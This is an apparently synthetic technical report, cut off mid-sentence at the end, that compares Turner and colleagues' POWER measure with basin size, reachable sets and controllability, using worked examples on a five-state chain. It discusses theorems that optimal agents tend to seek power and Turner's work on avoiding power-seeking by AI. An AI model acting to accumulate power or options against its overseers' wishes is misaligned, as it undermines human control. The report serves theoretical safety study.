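# Average attainable value compared with basin size, reachability and controllability

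## The question and the quantities it compares

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced POWER, a number assigned to each state of an environment. It measures how well an agent starting in that state could do on average over many possible goals. The measure makes precise the informal idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For example, money is useful for many goals, and a person under physical restraint can pursue few.

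Two older fields have measures that sound similar. Dynamical systems theory studies systems that change by a fixed rule. One of its standard measures is the size of a basin of attraction, roughly the share of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place. Control theory studies how to steer a system with chosen inputs, including which states the inputs can bring about and whether they can bring about all of them.

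Does any of these measures rank states in the same order as POWER? If one did, an analyst could compute whichever was easier and apply theorems about one to the other. A related question is whether a system that converges robustly, reaching the same target from many starting states and despite perturbations on the way, must move to states with more options. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most goals. A converging system, however, has one target and a fixed way of getting there. Whether the theorem's conclusion carries over to such a system depends on exactly how each term is defined.

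### Agents, policies and goals

POWER is a concept from the theory of sequential decisions, whose standard model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this model as having a set of states (the situations the decision maker can face), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the next state, possibly at random, for each state and action. It also has a discount rate γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes a reward one step later worth γ times the same reward now. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

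A chain of five states will do as an example for nearly everything that follows:

1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5

The agent can stay where it is in each of states 1 to 5, and from states 1 to 4 it can also move one step to the right. It cannot move left. The chain is a constructed example, with numbers calculated from the definitions rather than taken from a source.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent has a real choice in four of the five states, so the chain has 2⁴ = 16 policies. One is "always move right". Another, "stop at 3", moves right in states 1 and 2 and stays everywhere else. A policy and a starting state together determine the agent's path, or the probability of each path if the environment is random. Policies may also randomise between actions, but in a finite problem with discounting at least one non-random policy is always optimal, so the best of these 16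 is optimal overall.

A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents one possible goal. In the general model the reward can also depend on the action, but Turner and colleagues let it depend only on the state. The optimal value of a state is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from there. Suppose state 2 gives a reward of 0.6 per step, state 5 gives 1, the others give nothing, and the agent starts in state 2. With γ = 0.9, staying in state 2 is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Walking to state 5 yields 0.6 at once, nothing for two steps, and 1 per step from then on, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.89, which is the optimal value of state 2. With γ = 0.5, staying is better, because it is worth 1.2 and walking is worth only 0.85.

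Under the same reward function and γ = 0.9, state 5 has the highest optimal value, 10, even though an agent there has no choices left. Optimal value under a single reward function is therefore a poor measure of an agent's options. Turner and colleagues instead average over a distribution of reward functions. Their measure, POWER, is a state's average optimal value, normalised so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. It excludes the starting state's reward, which the agent collects whatever it does.

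The visit distribution of a policy lists the discounted time that the policy spends in each state. For "always move right" from state 4 at γ = 0.9, that is 1 for state 4 and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for state 5. A state's "options" are the visit distributions of all policies from that state, which together form its option set. From state 1, the 16 policies produce only five different visit distributions, because the distribution depends only on where the walk stops. There are two from state 4 and one from state 5.

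### Where systems settle and where inputs can take them

An attractor is a set of states that a system tends toward from everywhere nearby and does not leave once inside. The definition involves no agent, only a rule of motion. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, define a local attractor as a closed and bounded set that the motion maps onto itself and that draws in all states within some positive distance. It may be a single resting point, a cycle or something else. One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, with equations x′ = y and y′ = x − x³ − δy. For δ > 0 these describe, in effect, a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two hollows, at x = −1 and x = 1. The state of rest at the bottom of each hollow is an attractor.

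The basin of attraction of a target is the set of starting states from which the system ends up there. For the ball in the two hollows there are two basins, and the boundary between them consists of the states from which the ball comes to rest exactly on the hump. On the chain, a basin exists only once someone has picked a policy. Under "stop at 3" the basin of state 3 is {1, 2, 3}; under "always move right" the basin of state 5 is the whole chain. One way to turn a basin into a number is basin stability, the probability that a randomly perturbed state still lies in it. If a perturbation is equally likely to land the agent in any of the five states, "stop at 3" gives state 3 a basin stability of 3/5. (The figure depends on that assumption about perturbations, which is one source of later objections to basin size.)

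A perturbation is a change that the system's own rule does not produce. Krakovská and colleagues distinguish changes to the starting state, pushes that vary over time, and changes to the parameters of the rule itself. A perturbation can move the agent in ways its actions cannot, such as from state 5 back to state 1 when no action leads left. An agent that follows "always move right" recovers from any such displacement. An agent that follows "stop at 3" and has reached its target recovers if it is knocked to state 1 or 2, but never recovers if it is knocked to state 4 or 5.

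The forward reachable set again takes choice into account. *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification and Monte Carlo* (2019) defines it as all the states to which a system may evolve, in a given time, from a given initial set under any allowable input. From state 3 of the chain, given at least two steps, it is {3, 4, 5}. Some authors distinguish the states reachable at exactly a given time from those reachable at or before that time, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses "tube" only for the second set. On the chain the two sets are the same, because an agent that arrives early can wait.

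The backward reachable set contains the states from which some choice of actions can bring about a given target. For target 3 on the chain, it is {1, 2, 3}. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) reviews a wide range of similar but different definitions of the term. They differ mostly in who controls the inputs. Bansal and colleagues work with two players. In their example of two aircraft, the target is the set of states in which the planes are within five miles of each other horizontally. One aircraft's input is treated as the control and the other's as a disturbance, and the backward reachable set contains the states from which a collision may follow despite the best control. In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) distinguish two sets. Their "backreachable" set contains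 the states from which some permitted input leads to the target, and their "backprojection" set contains only those from which one particular controller, a neural network, leads there.

That last distinction matters when comparing reachability with basins. Under the policy "always stay", the agent reaches state 3 only if it starts there, so the policy's own set is {3}, while the backward reachable set is still {1, 2, 3}. A basin resembles a backprojection set with unlimited time, except that the system must also settle in the target. Under "always move right", the agent passes through state 3 from states 1 and 2 and keeps going, so state 3 has no basin.

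A system is controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other. Sontag (1998), in *Mathematical Control Theory*, gives the example of a linearised pendulum, which the right force can take from any position and velocity to any other. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, find that a stick balanced on a moving palm is also controllable, at least in the approximation that holds near the upright position. The chain is not controllable, because no sequence of actions leads from state 5 back to state 1. Adding a single action from state 5 to state 1 would make it controllable. *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction* describes controllability as a yes-or-no property, but allows speaking informally of degrees. Either way, controllability is a property of the whole system, unlike POWER, which gives each state its own number.

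### Flint's optimizing systems

None of these definitions covers which systems count as pursuing a target. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on the foundations of agency, no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. Of the proposed definitions, Alex Flint's is the closest to dynamical systems theory. On his account, an optimizing system tends to evolve toward a target set of configurations from any point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and still tends toward the same target if perturbed on the way.

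His simplest example is a ball in a valley. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom. If someone pushes the ball or changes its speed while it is rolling, it still ends up at the bottom. But the system tolerates only some kinds of interference. If someone replaces the ball with a cube, the cube may stay where it is.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target and starting positions are the same, but the system can now overcome more obstacles. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck behind it, while a capable robot lifts the ball over. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, from weak to strong optimization. The robot also has weak points that the ball didn't. A tiny change to its memory can disable it, or can make it pursue a different target just as well (what Flint calls retargetability).

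The basin must be larger than the target, which excludes some systems. A capped bottle of water fails this requirement because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, and a drop that gets outside does not return. A satellite fails for a similar reason, since a nudge moves it to a new orbit and it has no tendency to go back. On the chain, "always stay" fails, while "always move right" passes, with state 5 as the target and all five states as the basin. As the agent converges under "always move right", the number of states it can still reach drops from five to one.

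The clause about perturbations matters when pushes keep coming before the system can settle, or when they affect something the description of the state leaves out, such as the shape of the ball. If a single push leaves the system inside the basin, the clause is redundant, because the system then converges by the definition of a basin.

Flint treats the robot, the ball and the valley as one closed system rather than separating an optimizer from the object it optimizes, because many converging systems can't be divided that way. A tree grows toward its full size and can sprout again after someone cuts it at the trunk, but no part of it is an optimizer acting on the rest. Another reason is that the robot's program is stored in memory cells, which a perturbation can hit as easily as it can hit the ball. A change to the program is a change of state in Flint's closed system, whereas it would change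 the rule of motion in a model that placed the program outside the system.

POWER depends on a maximum over policies, so it cannot start from a closed system, which has only one possible course. If one computes it anyway, with a single action in every state and the same reward distribution for all states, every state's POWER equals the mean reward, because the discount weights add up to the same total from every starting state. This result is derived here from the definition, not quoted from a source. It agrees with a case that Turner and colleagues work out, a terminal state, whose POWER is 1/2 when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1.

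So finding the POWER of the ball-and-robot system requires letting the robot's decision rule vary while holding the robot's body, the ball and the valley fixed. This is fairly natural for the robot, but the ball alone has no decision rule to vary, and it is hard to say what the tree's actions would be. Conversely, a Markov decision process has no basins until someone fixes a policy, which makes it a closed system of Flint's kind.

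### What each quantity holds fixed

The quantities differ in which of three things the analyst fixes in advance: the starting state, the target and the policy.

| Quantity | Start | Target or goal | Policy | Result | On the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | fixed | varies over a distribution of reward functions | varies; the best one for each reward function counts | a number for each state | one number for each of states 1 to 5 |
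| Forward reachable set | fixed | varies; any end state counts | varies | a set of states | from 3: {3, 4, 5} |
| Backward reachable set | varies | fixed | varies | a set of states | for 3: {1, 2, 3} |
| Basin of attraction | varies | fixed | fixed | a set of states | for 3 under "stop at 3": {1, 2, 3}; under "always stay": {3} |
| Controllability | varies | varies | varies | yes or no | no |

POWER and the basin of attraction differ in all three columns. The POWER of state 3 measures how well an agent starting there can do across many goals, using the best policy for each. The basin of state 3 is the set of starting states from which a single fixed policy leads to state 3. Its size therefore depends on the target and the policy, not on what an agent could do after arriving. The forward reachable set is a more plausible stand-in for POWER because it also fixes the start and leaves the choice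 of policy free. However, unlike POWER, it doesn't account for how long the agent takes to reach each state or how much the extra states are worth to an agent that can settle in only one of them.

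## How to compute the average attainable value of a state

Before calculating the average attainable value of a state, the analyst has to choose a model of the environment, a distribution over reward functions and a discount rate. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the dynamics: the states, the actions and the rule that gives the next state, without any rewards.
2. Choose a probability distribution over reward functions.
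3. Choose a discount rate γ.
4. List the visit distributions that the policies produce from the state in question.
5. For each reward function, find the visit distribution that collects the most reward.
6. Average these best results over the distribution of reward functions.

### From visit distributions to POWER

Turner and colleagues write the visit distribution of a policy π from a state s as a vector with one entry per state:

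f(π, s) = e(s₀) + γ·e(s₁) + γ²·e(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the starting state s, sₜ is the state t steps later, and e(x) is the vector with a 1 in the entry for state x and 0 everywhere else. In a random environment, each term is an expected value.

On the five-state chain, an agent that starts in state 3 with γ = 0.9 has three visit distributions:

- stop at 3: (0, 0, 10, 0, 0)
- stop at 4: (0, 0, 1, 9, 0)
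- stop at 5: (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1)

A policy's value under a reward function is the sum of its vector's entries, each multiplied by the reward of the corresponding state. Suppose the draw in step 5 gives rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 to states 3, 4 and 5. Then stopping at 3 is worth 5, stopping at 4 is worth 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3, and stopping at 5 is worth 0.5 + 0.18 + 5.67 = 6.35, which is the optimal value. The list of vectors doesn't depend on the rewards, so it can be reused for every draw.

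The average optimal value is the mean of these maxima:

V(s, γ) = E[ max over f of f · r ]

where r is the vector of rewards, drawn from the chosen distribution, and f ranges over the option set of s. The maximum has to come inside the average, because the agent picks its policy knowing its goal. If the analyst averaged first, with every state's reward uniform between 0 and 1, all three vectors above would score 10 × 1/2 = 5, and having three of them would be worth no more than having one.

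POWER leaves out the starting state's reward, which the agent cannot influence, and rescales the rest. The rescaling is needed because the entries of every visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Turner and colleagues define it as:

POWER(s, γ) = E[ max over f of ((1 − γ)/γ) · (f − e(s)) · r ] = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*(s) − r(s) ]

where V\*(s) is the optimal value of s under the reward function drawn. Subtracting e(s) removes the visit at time zero, and the remaining entries add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore the expected reward per step, in a discounted average over all steps after the start, for an agent that chooses the best policy for each goal. In the example, the best policy scores (6.35 − 0.5)/9 = 0.65.

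Subtracting the starting state's reward can change how two states compare. Suppose state 5 always gives a reward of 1 and the other states give nothing. At γ = 0.9, state 5 has an optimal value of 10 and state 4 has one of 9, even though an agent in state 4 can spend every future step in state 5. The difference is the reward at time zero, which POWER excludes, so both states have a POWER of 1. Staying in the starting state still counts as an option, because the agent collects that state's reward on every later step.

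A visit distribution can be left off the list without changing the maximum if it is never the single best choice under any reward function and discount rate. Turner and colleagues call these visit distributions dominated. One example is the visit distribution of a policy that alternates forever between two states when the agent could also stay in either. Alternating never beats staying in whichever state has the higher reward.

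### The best of k uniform rewards

If an agent can settle in any one of k states and the journey there counts for nothing, POWER is the expected value of the best of k rewards. For independent rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1, this has a simple form. The best of k rewards is at most x exactly when all k of them are at most x, which has probability xᵏ. The best therefore exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵏ. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the expected value equals the integral of this probability:

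∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

The average attainable value is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 5/6 with five. Going from k options to k + 1 adds 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so the second option adds 1/6 and the fifth adds only 1/30.

The chain fits this case as γ approaches 1, because the share of the total that comes from steps spent moving then approaches zero. The agent can settle in five states from state 1, four from state 2, and so on down to one from state 5. The POWER of states 1 to 5 is therefore 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2.

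For smaller γ, the rewards an agent collects on its way to a state also affect the value. From state 3, the three options are worth r₃, r₄ and (1 − γ)r₄ + γr₅ after the subtraction and rescaling, where rᵢ is the reward of state i. The last option includes r₄ because the agent spends one step in state 4 on its way to state 5. The average of the largest of the three over uniform rewards is 2/3 + γ(1 + γ)/24. The same method, applied one state at a time from the right, gives the rest of this table. These values are derived here from the definition, not taken from a source.

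| Discount rate | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ → 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.738 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| γ → 1 | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

### How the analyst's choices change the answer

The discount rate γ determines how far ahead options count. As γ approaches 0, only the next step matters, and states 1 to 4 tie because each has exactly two next states. At γ = 0.5, the value of state 1 is higher than that of state 2 by less than 0.001. The gap grows to 0.033 in the limit γ → 1. The values of states 4 and 5 don't change with γ, because every option there begins within one step.

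The model of the environment determines what counts as a separate option. Suppose that when the agent leaves state 4, it can choose whether a lamp in state 5 will be on or off. If the analyst includes the lamp in the model, state 5 becomes two terminal states with separate rewards. In the limit γ → 1, the POWER of state 1 then rises from 5/6 to 6/7 and that of state 4 from 2/3 to 3/4, even though the physical environment is the same.

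Daniel Filan raised a similar point about Pac-Man when he interviewed Turner on the podcast AXRP. If the game-over screen shows how the game went, there are many possible final screens. Agents that maximise average reward then tend to stay alive, because they can reach most of those screens only by avoiding an early death. Turner accepted that if every game ends in the same screen, such agents need not prefer to stay alive.

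The reward distribution matters most. Even if rewards are independent and identically distributed, the distribution's shape affects how much POWER differs between states. Let each state's reward be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In the limit γ → 1, a state with k places to settle then has a POWER of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.01, state 1 has a POWER of 0.049 and state 5 has 0.01, so POWER is nearly proportional to the number of options. With p = 0.9, the values are 0.99999 and 0.9, and extra options add little because any one state probably has reward 1. Independence matters too. If all five states always share a single uniform reward, every state has a POWER of 1/2, and extra options don't increase it.

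A reward distribution can also reverse the order of the states. At γ = 0.9, if state 5 always has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, states 1 to 5 score 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 1. The scores now rise along the chain, even though later states have fewer options.

To see how far this can go, take five states from the environment that Turner and colleagues use to illustrate their definitions, with simpler labels:

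- T is a terminal state.
- From L the agent can stay or move to L′, but from L′ it can only return to L.
- From R the agent can stay or move to R′, and at R′ it can again stay or return.

No path connects the L states, the R states and T to one another. With independent uniform rewards, T has a POWER of 1/2 and R has 2/3. L lies between them, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.588 at γ = 0.9, because an agent that prefers L′ can be there only every other step. But if the distribution puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 to T and 0 to every other state, T has a POWER of 1, which is the maximum, and L and R have 0. So a state with no choices can have maximal POWER, and whether T has less POWER than R depends on the reward distribution.

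### Comparing states over all permutations

Turner and colleagues answer by comparing states under many distributions over reward functions. Permuting the states in a distribution assigns the same rewards to different states. The orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions that these permutations produce. For example, the distribution concentrated on T has an orbit of five members, one for each state that could receive the reward of 1.

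The next step is to count the members of the orbit under which R has strictly more POWER than L, and those under which L has strictly more than R. This is like a vote among the members of the orbit. If the count for R is at least as high as the count for L for every starting distribution, then R has at least as much POWER as L for "most" distributions. The comparison also covers individual reward functions, because a distribution may put all its weight on one reward function.

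The two counts below, calculated here from the definition, assume that γ is strictly between 0 and 1. When one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, R has the higher value if the rewarded state is R or R′, L has the higher value if it is L or L′, and the two tie in the one remaining case. When two states have a reward of 1, R has the higher value in five of the ten possible placements, L has the higher value in three, and they tie in two. So "most" can mean a modest majority or, as in the first count, no majority.

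By Proposition 6.6, if the option set of a state s contains a copy of the non-dominated options of a state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1. A copy is made by relabelling the states, swapping some of them in pairs and leaving the rest unchanged. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then for γ strictly between 0 and 1 it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions.

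The condition holds for R and L. Swapping L with R and L′ with R′ turns the agent's options at L, staying there or alternating between L and L′, into staying at R or alternating between R and R′. Both of these are available from R. An agent at R can also settle at R′, which corresponds to no option at L.

The proof matches each distribution D with a distribution D\* in which the paired states have exchanged rewards. Suppose L has more POWER than R under D. Everything the agent can do from L under D, it can do from R under D\*, so R has at least as much POWER under D\* as L has under D. Exchanging the rewards again restores D, so by the same argument L has at most as much POWER under D\* as R has under D. R therefore has more POWER than L under D\*. Each distribution that gives L more POWER has its own partner that gives R more, so the distributions that favor L cannot outnumber those that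 favor R.

If rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting the states leaves the reward distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so "for most distributions" becomes an inequality for that distribution. This is why we can show that R has a higher average attainable value than L in the uniform case without counting orbit members.

On AXRP, Turner called the need for an exact match "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". He guessed that a slightly weaker conclusion would survive a tiny change to the dynamics. In the chain, the requirement holds for states 2 and 4, because swapping 4 with 2 and 5 with 3 turns both of state 4's options into options of state 2.

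For states 1 and 2 it fails at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. A copy of state 2's options would have to shift every label one place to the left, sending 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and so on, and this shift does not exchange states in pairs. The conclusion fails as well. Give a reward of 1 to a single state, and state 1 has more POWER than state 2 only if the rewarded state is state 1 itself. They tie if it is state 2. If it is state 3, 4 or 5, state 2 is ahead because it is one step closer. State 2 wins the vote by 3 to 1, although state 1 has more POWER under independent uniform rewards at the same discount rate. (This example, too, is derived here and not taken from a source.)

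The conflict disappears as γ approaches 1 and the extra step stops mattering. State 1 then has at least as much POWER as state 2 under every distribution, because an agent in state 1 can settle wherever an agent in state 2 can. For the chain, the ranking 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 is therefore robust to changes in the reward distribution only when the agent barely discounts.

### What the counting assumes

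The vote gives every member of an orbit the same weight, but Turner and colleagues point out that some members may be more likely than others to be someone's actual goal. In the count with two rewarded states, five placements favoured R and three favoured L. A designer who deliberately rewards L and L′ has picked one of those three, and the count does not measure how likely a designer is to do that.

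The authors defend equal weights as a reasonable expectation when nothing is known about the reward function. They accept that something usually is known in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that designers may find it difficult to avoid those that reward harmful power-seeking. This may well be right, but it is a claim about designers and doesn't follow from the proposition.

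The vote is also limited to comparing two states at a time, so a list of pairwise results does not show that most reward functions rank all the states in that order. Turner and colleagues note that the distributions under which T has no more POWER than L need not be the ones under which L has no more than R. For example, among the five placements of a single reward of 1, T has no more POWER than L in four, and L has no more than R in three. Both hold in only two, when the rewarded state is R or R′.

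### Agents that do not find the best policy

POWER assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues give an example in their Appendix C of why this can be misleading. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win.

A version of POWER for limited agents replaces the maximum over policies with a function, pol. This function takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. The agent's score is the average reward per step that these policies collect after the first move. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the score equals ordinary POWER.

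In one example, an agent has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to state A and half to state B. At A, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. At B, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find three of the terminal states, but almost certainly never the two that each require a single specific action at B.

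With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, a state from which the agent knows how to reach k terminal states scores k/(k + 1). At the start, an agent that knows how to reach three terminal states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. Whether A or B offers more options depends on what the agent knows as well as on the environment. Ordinary POWER is 2/3 at A and 3/4 at B. For the agent that knows how to reach only three terminal states, A still scores 2/3, but B scores 1/2 because the agent can reach only one outcome from there.

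Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that knows nothing yet and acts at random regardless of its reward function. It therefore gets only the mean reward, here 1/2, as a closed system does.

Appendix C changes the measure but does not show which actions limited agents will tend to take. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses that question by extending the power-seeking theorems from optimal policies to a wide range of decision-making procedures, provided that changing a procedure's parameters can redirect it toward different outcomes.

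## Comparing average attainable value with the size of the reachable set

The size of the forward reachable set is easier to compute than POWER, because counting states doesn't require a reward distribution. For one kind of goal, the two measures are equal.

### Where counting states gives the same answer

Suppose that every goal consists of getting to one particular state, that success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and that the agent doesn't mind how long it takes. In a deterministic environment, the best policy for a goal succeeds if the goal state is in the reachable set and fails otherwise. If all n states are equally likely to be the goal, the average over goals is

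(number of states reachable from s) / n

On the five-state chain, this gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for states 1 to 5. The equality follows from the definitions. Both it and the worked numbers below were derived for this report, except where a source is named.

The match extends to POWER itself if the agent can stay in every state it can reach. If each reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, and all are equally likely, the POWER of the five states is again 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as γ approaches 1. Each extra reachable state adds 0.2 to the average because it is the only state rewarded by one of the five functions. With independent uniform rewards, the order is the same, but the scores run from 5/6 down to 1/2 and are spaced differently, because an extra state helps only when its reward is higher than that of every other reachable state.

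With discounting, the match is no longer exact. At γ = 0.9, the goal of being in state 5 contributes 0.9³ = 0.729 to the score of state 1, because the agent needs four steps to get there. The five states score 0.888, 0.742, 0.58, 0.4 and 0.2. State 2 does better than state 1 on three goals and worse on one, but state 1 still has the higher score because it gains 1 on that one goal, which state 2 can't achieve, and loses at most 0.1 on each of the other three.

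Both measures also either rise or stay the same when an action is added. The new action adds visit distributions and removes none, so the best one available for each reward function is at least as good as before, and the reachable set is at least as large. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the expected value of the highest reward in the whole environment. A state attains this maximum if the agent can get from there to every state in one step and can stay in each of them. For the chain with uniform rewards, the maximum is 5/6. The agent can reach every state from state 1, but the POWER of state 1 at γ = 0.9 is only 0.791 because most states are more than one step away.

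A new action never lowers POWER, but moving to a state with a larger reachable set can. Suppose the agent has no choice for ten steps and can then pick one of five terminal states. Turner shows in his thesis that if the first ℓ steps are forced and rewards are independent and identically distributed, then

POWER at the start = (1 − γ^ℓ) · (mean reward) + γ^ℓ · (POWER at the end of the forced steps)

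With ℓ = 10, γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is 0.651 × 0.5 + 0.349 × 0.833 = 0.616. A state from which the agent can go straight to either of two terminal states has a higher POWER, 0.667, even though the agent can reach only 2 other states from it, compared with 15 from the first.

As γ approaches 1, the delay stops mattering and the first state's POWER rises to 5/6. Turner proves that, in this limit, if an agent in state s can reach state s′ with probability 1, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for any reward distribution. In a deterministic environment, this result applies whenever the reachable set of s contains that of s′, because s′ belongs to its own reachable set and s can therefore reach it. When neither set contains the other, the result does not apply, which leaves only their sizes to compare.

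### Why extra states add less and less

With uniform rewards, POWER grows as k/(k + 1), where k is the number of terminal states to choose from, so each additional terminal state adds less. Ranking states by POWER still gives the same order as ranking them by k. The slowing growth matters when an action has random results, because Turner and colleagues compare actions by the expected POWER of the next state.

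Suppose one action leads to a state with four terminal states to choose from, and another leads with equal probability to a state with only one or a state with nine. The second action has the higher expected number of options, 5 against 4, but the lower expected POWER, (1/2 + 9/10)/2 = 0.7 against 0.8. An analyst who used the count in place of POWER would recommend the second action, which has a fifty per cent chance of leaving only one option.

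This reversal depends on the reward distribution. If each state's reward is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the four certain options score 0.039 and the gamble scores 0.048. Because good states are so rare, nine chances of finding one are worth more than twice as much as four, and choosing by the count gives the right action.

### Reaching a state without being able to stay there

In the example from Turner and colleagues, L and R each have a reachable set of two states, so counting reachable states does not distinguish them. They differ because the agent can stay in R′ but must leave L′ after one step.

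Let r be the reward of L and r′ the reward of L′. An agent that stays in L gets r at every step. An agent that alternates spends a share 1/(1 + γ) of its discounted time after the start in L′ and the rest in L. Alternating is better if r′ is higher than r, and its advantage is then (r′ − r)/(1 + γ). For two independent uniform rewards, the average of r′ − r, with negative values set to zero, is 1/6. Therefore

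POWER of L = 1/2 + 1/(6(1 + γ))

POWER of R = 1/2 + 1/6

At γ = 0.5, L scores about 0.61 and R scores 0.67. These values match Turner and colleagues' formulas. As γ approaches 1, access to L′ adds exactly half as much as access to R′, because the agent can be in L′ only half the time.

A more careful count that leaves out dominated visit distributions doesn't help here, because L and R each have two non-dominated options. At L, they are staying and alternating, and at R, they are settling in R and settling in R′. The two options at L overlap, since an agent that alternates still spends much of its time in L. Those at R have nothing in common after the start, so the choice between them makes more difference.

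### States that the agent reaches only by chance

In a random environment, the reachable set can include either only the states that the agent can reach with certainty or all those it can reach with positive probability. The two sets differ if we add a state 0 to the chain, from which a fair coin toss sends the agent to state 1 or state 5. From state 0, the agent can reach all five original states with positive probability, but only state 5 with certainty, because it can still walk there if it lands in state 1.

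In the limit γ → 1, the POWER of state 0 is the average of 5/6 and 1/2, which is 2/3. State 4, where the agent has two certain options, has the same POWER, although neither count gives two for state 0. State 0 also has less POWER than state 1, even though the agent can reach state 1 from state 0. Turner notes that his result about reachable states fails when the probability of reaching the other state is below 1, as it is here.

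The thesis also bounds POWER in the limit γ → 0, where only the next step matters. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, POWER is at least the expected maximum of m rewards and at most the expected maximum of n, where m is the number of next states the agent can reach with certainty and n is the number it can reach with positive probability. These bounds can be far apart. Suppose the agent has two actions, each leading with equal probability to one of two terminal states, and all four terminal states are different. The agent can't guarantee reaching any of them, so m = 0, but n = 4, which gives an upper bound of 4/5 for rewards uniform on [0, 1].

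The agent can choose only which coin to toss, and it picks the one whose two rewards have the higher average. The expected value of that higher average is 1/2 + 7/60 = 0.617. It is the same at every γ because the agent is in a terminal state after one step. Four states reached by coin toss are therefore worth less to the agent than two states it can choose between directly (0.667).

### Bounds on POWER from the number of reachable states

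A count can still limit how high POWER could be. For each number of steps t, let N(t) be the number of states in which the agent could be after exactly t steps. The agent can do no better than to be in the best of these states at every step. For independent rewards from one continuous distribution on the unit interval, Turner proves that

POWER(s, γ) ≤ (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(t−1) · E[best of N(t) rewards]

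where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. From state 3 of the chain, the agent could be in either of two states after one step and in any of three from then on. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.742, very close to the actual value of 0.738. It works less well for L. The agent could be in either of two states at every step, which gives a bound of 2/3, but its POWER at γ = 0.5 is only 0.611.

A lower bound would be more useful to someone who wants to infer high POWER from a large reachable set. Turner's thesis proposes one as Conjecture F.209, without a proof. Let N be the number of states that the agent can reach with certainty after exactly t steps and at no other time, and let w = (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), the weight that POWER gives to step t. The conjecture is that

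POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − w) · (mean reward) + w · E[best of N rewards]

The reasoning behind the conjecture is that the agent can choose the best of N states at step t and should do no worse than average at the other steps. But choosing well at one step can force the agent to do badly later. Turner gives a case in which POWER equals the expected better of two rewards plus γ times the expected worse one, divided by 1 + γ. This happens if the agent can choose which of two states to enter first and must then alternate between them. With uniform rewards, it averages 2/3 on odd steps and 1/3 on even ones, so its POWER at γ = 0.5 is 0.556. The conjectured formula, with t = 1 and N = 2, would give 0.583. This isn't a counterexample, but only because the conjecture excludes cases where the agent can be in either state at several different times.

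Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees little when the agent is patient. For an agent that can choose among 100 states at the first step, the lower bound is only 0.549 at γ = 0.9 and 0.505 at γ = 0.99. The bound can't be much higher in general, because all 100 states might lead to the same terminal state, leaving the agent no choice after the first step. A large reachable set guarantees lasting options only if the agent can stay in those states or keep choosing after it reaches them.

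Turner states a related conjecture in terms of empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry about later states. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. A lower bound on POWER in terms of the number of reachable states could therefore also be written in terms of empowerment.

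### Mean width instead of volume

A count doesn't measure how much the options differ. To include these differences, we can represent each visit distribution f as a point in a space with one axis per state, and each reward function r as an arrow in the same space. The value of a policy is then the dot product f · r, which is highest for the point furthest in the direction of the arrow.

The function that gives this highest value for every arrow is the support function. Haddad and Halder (2019), in *The Convex Geometry of Integrator Reach Sets*, use it to measure the reachable sets of simple control systems. For a set K it is

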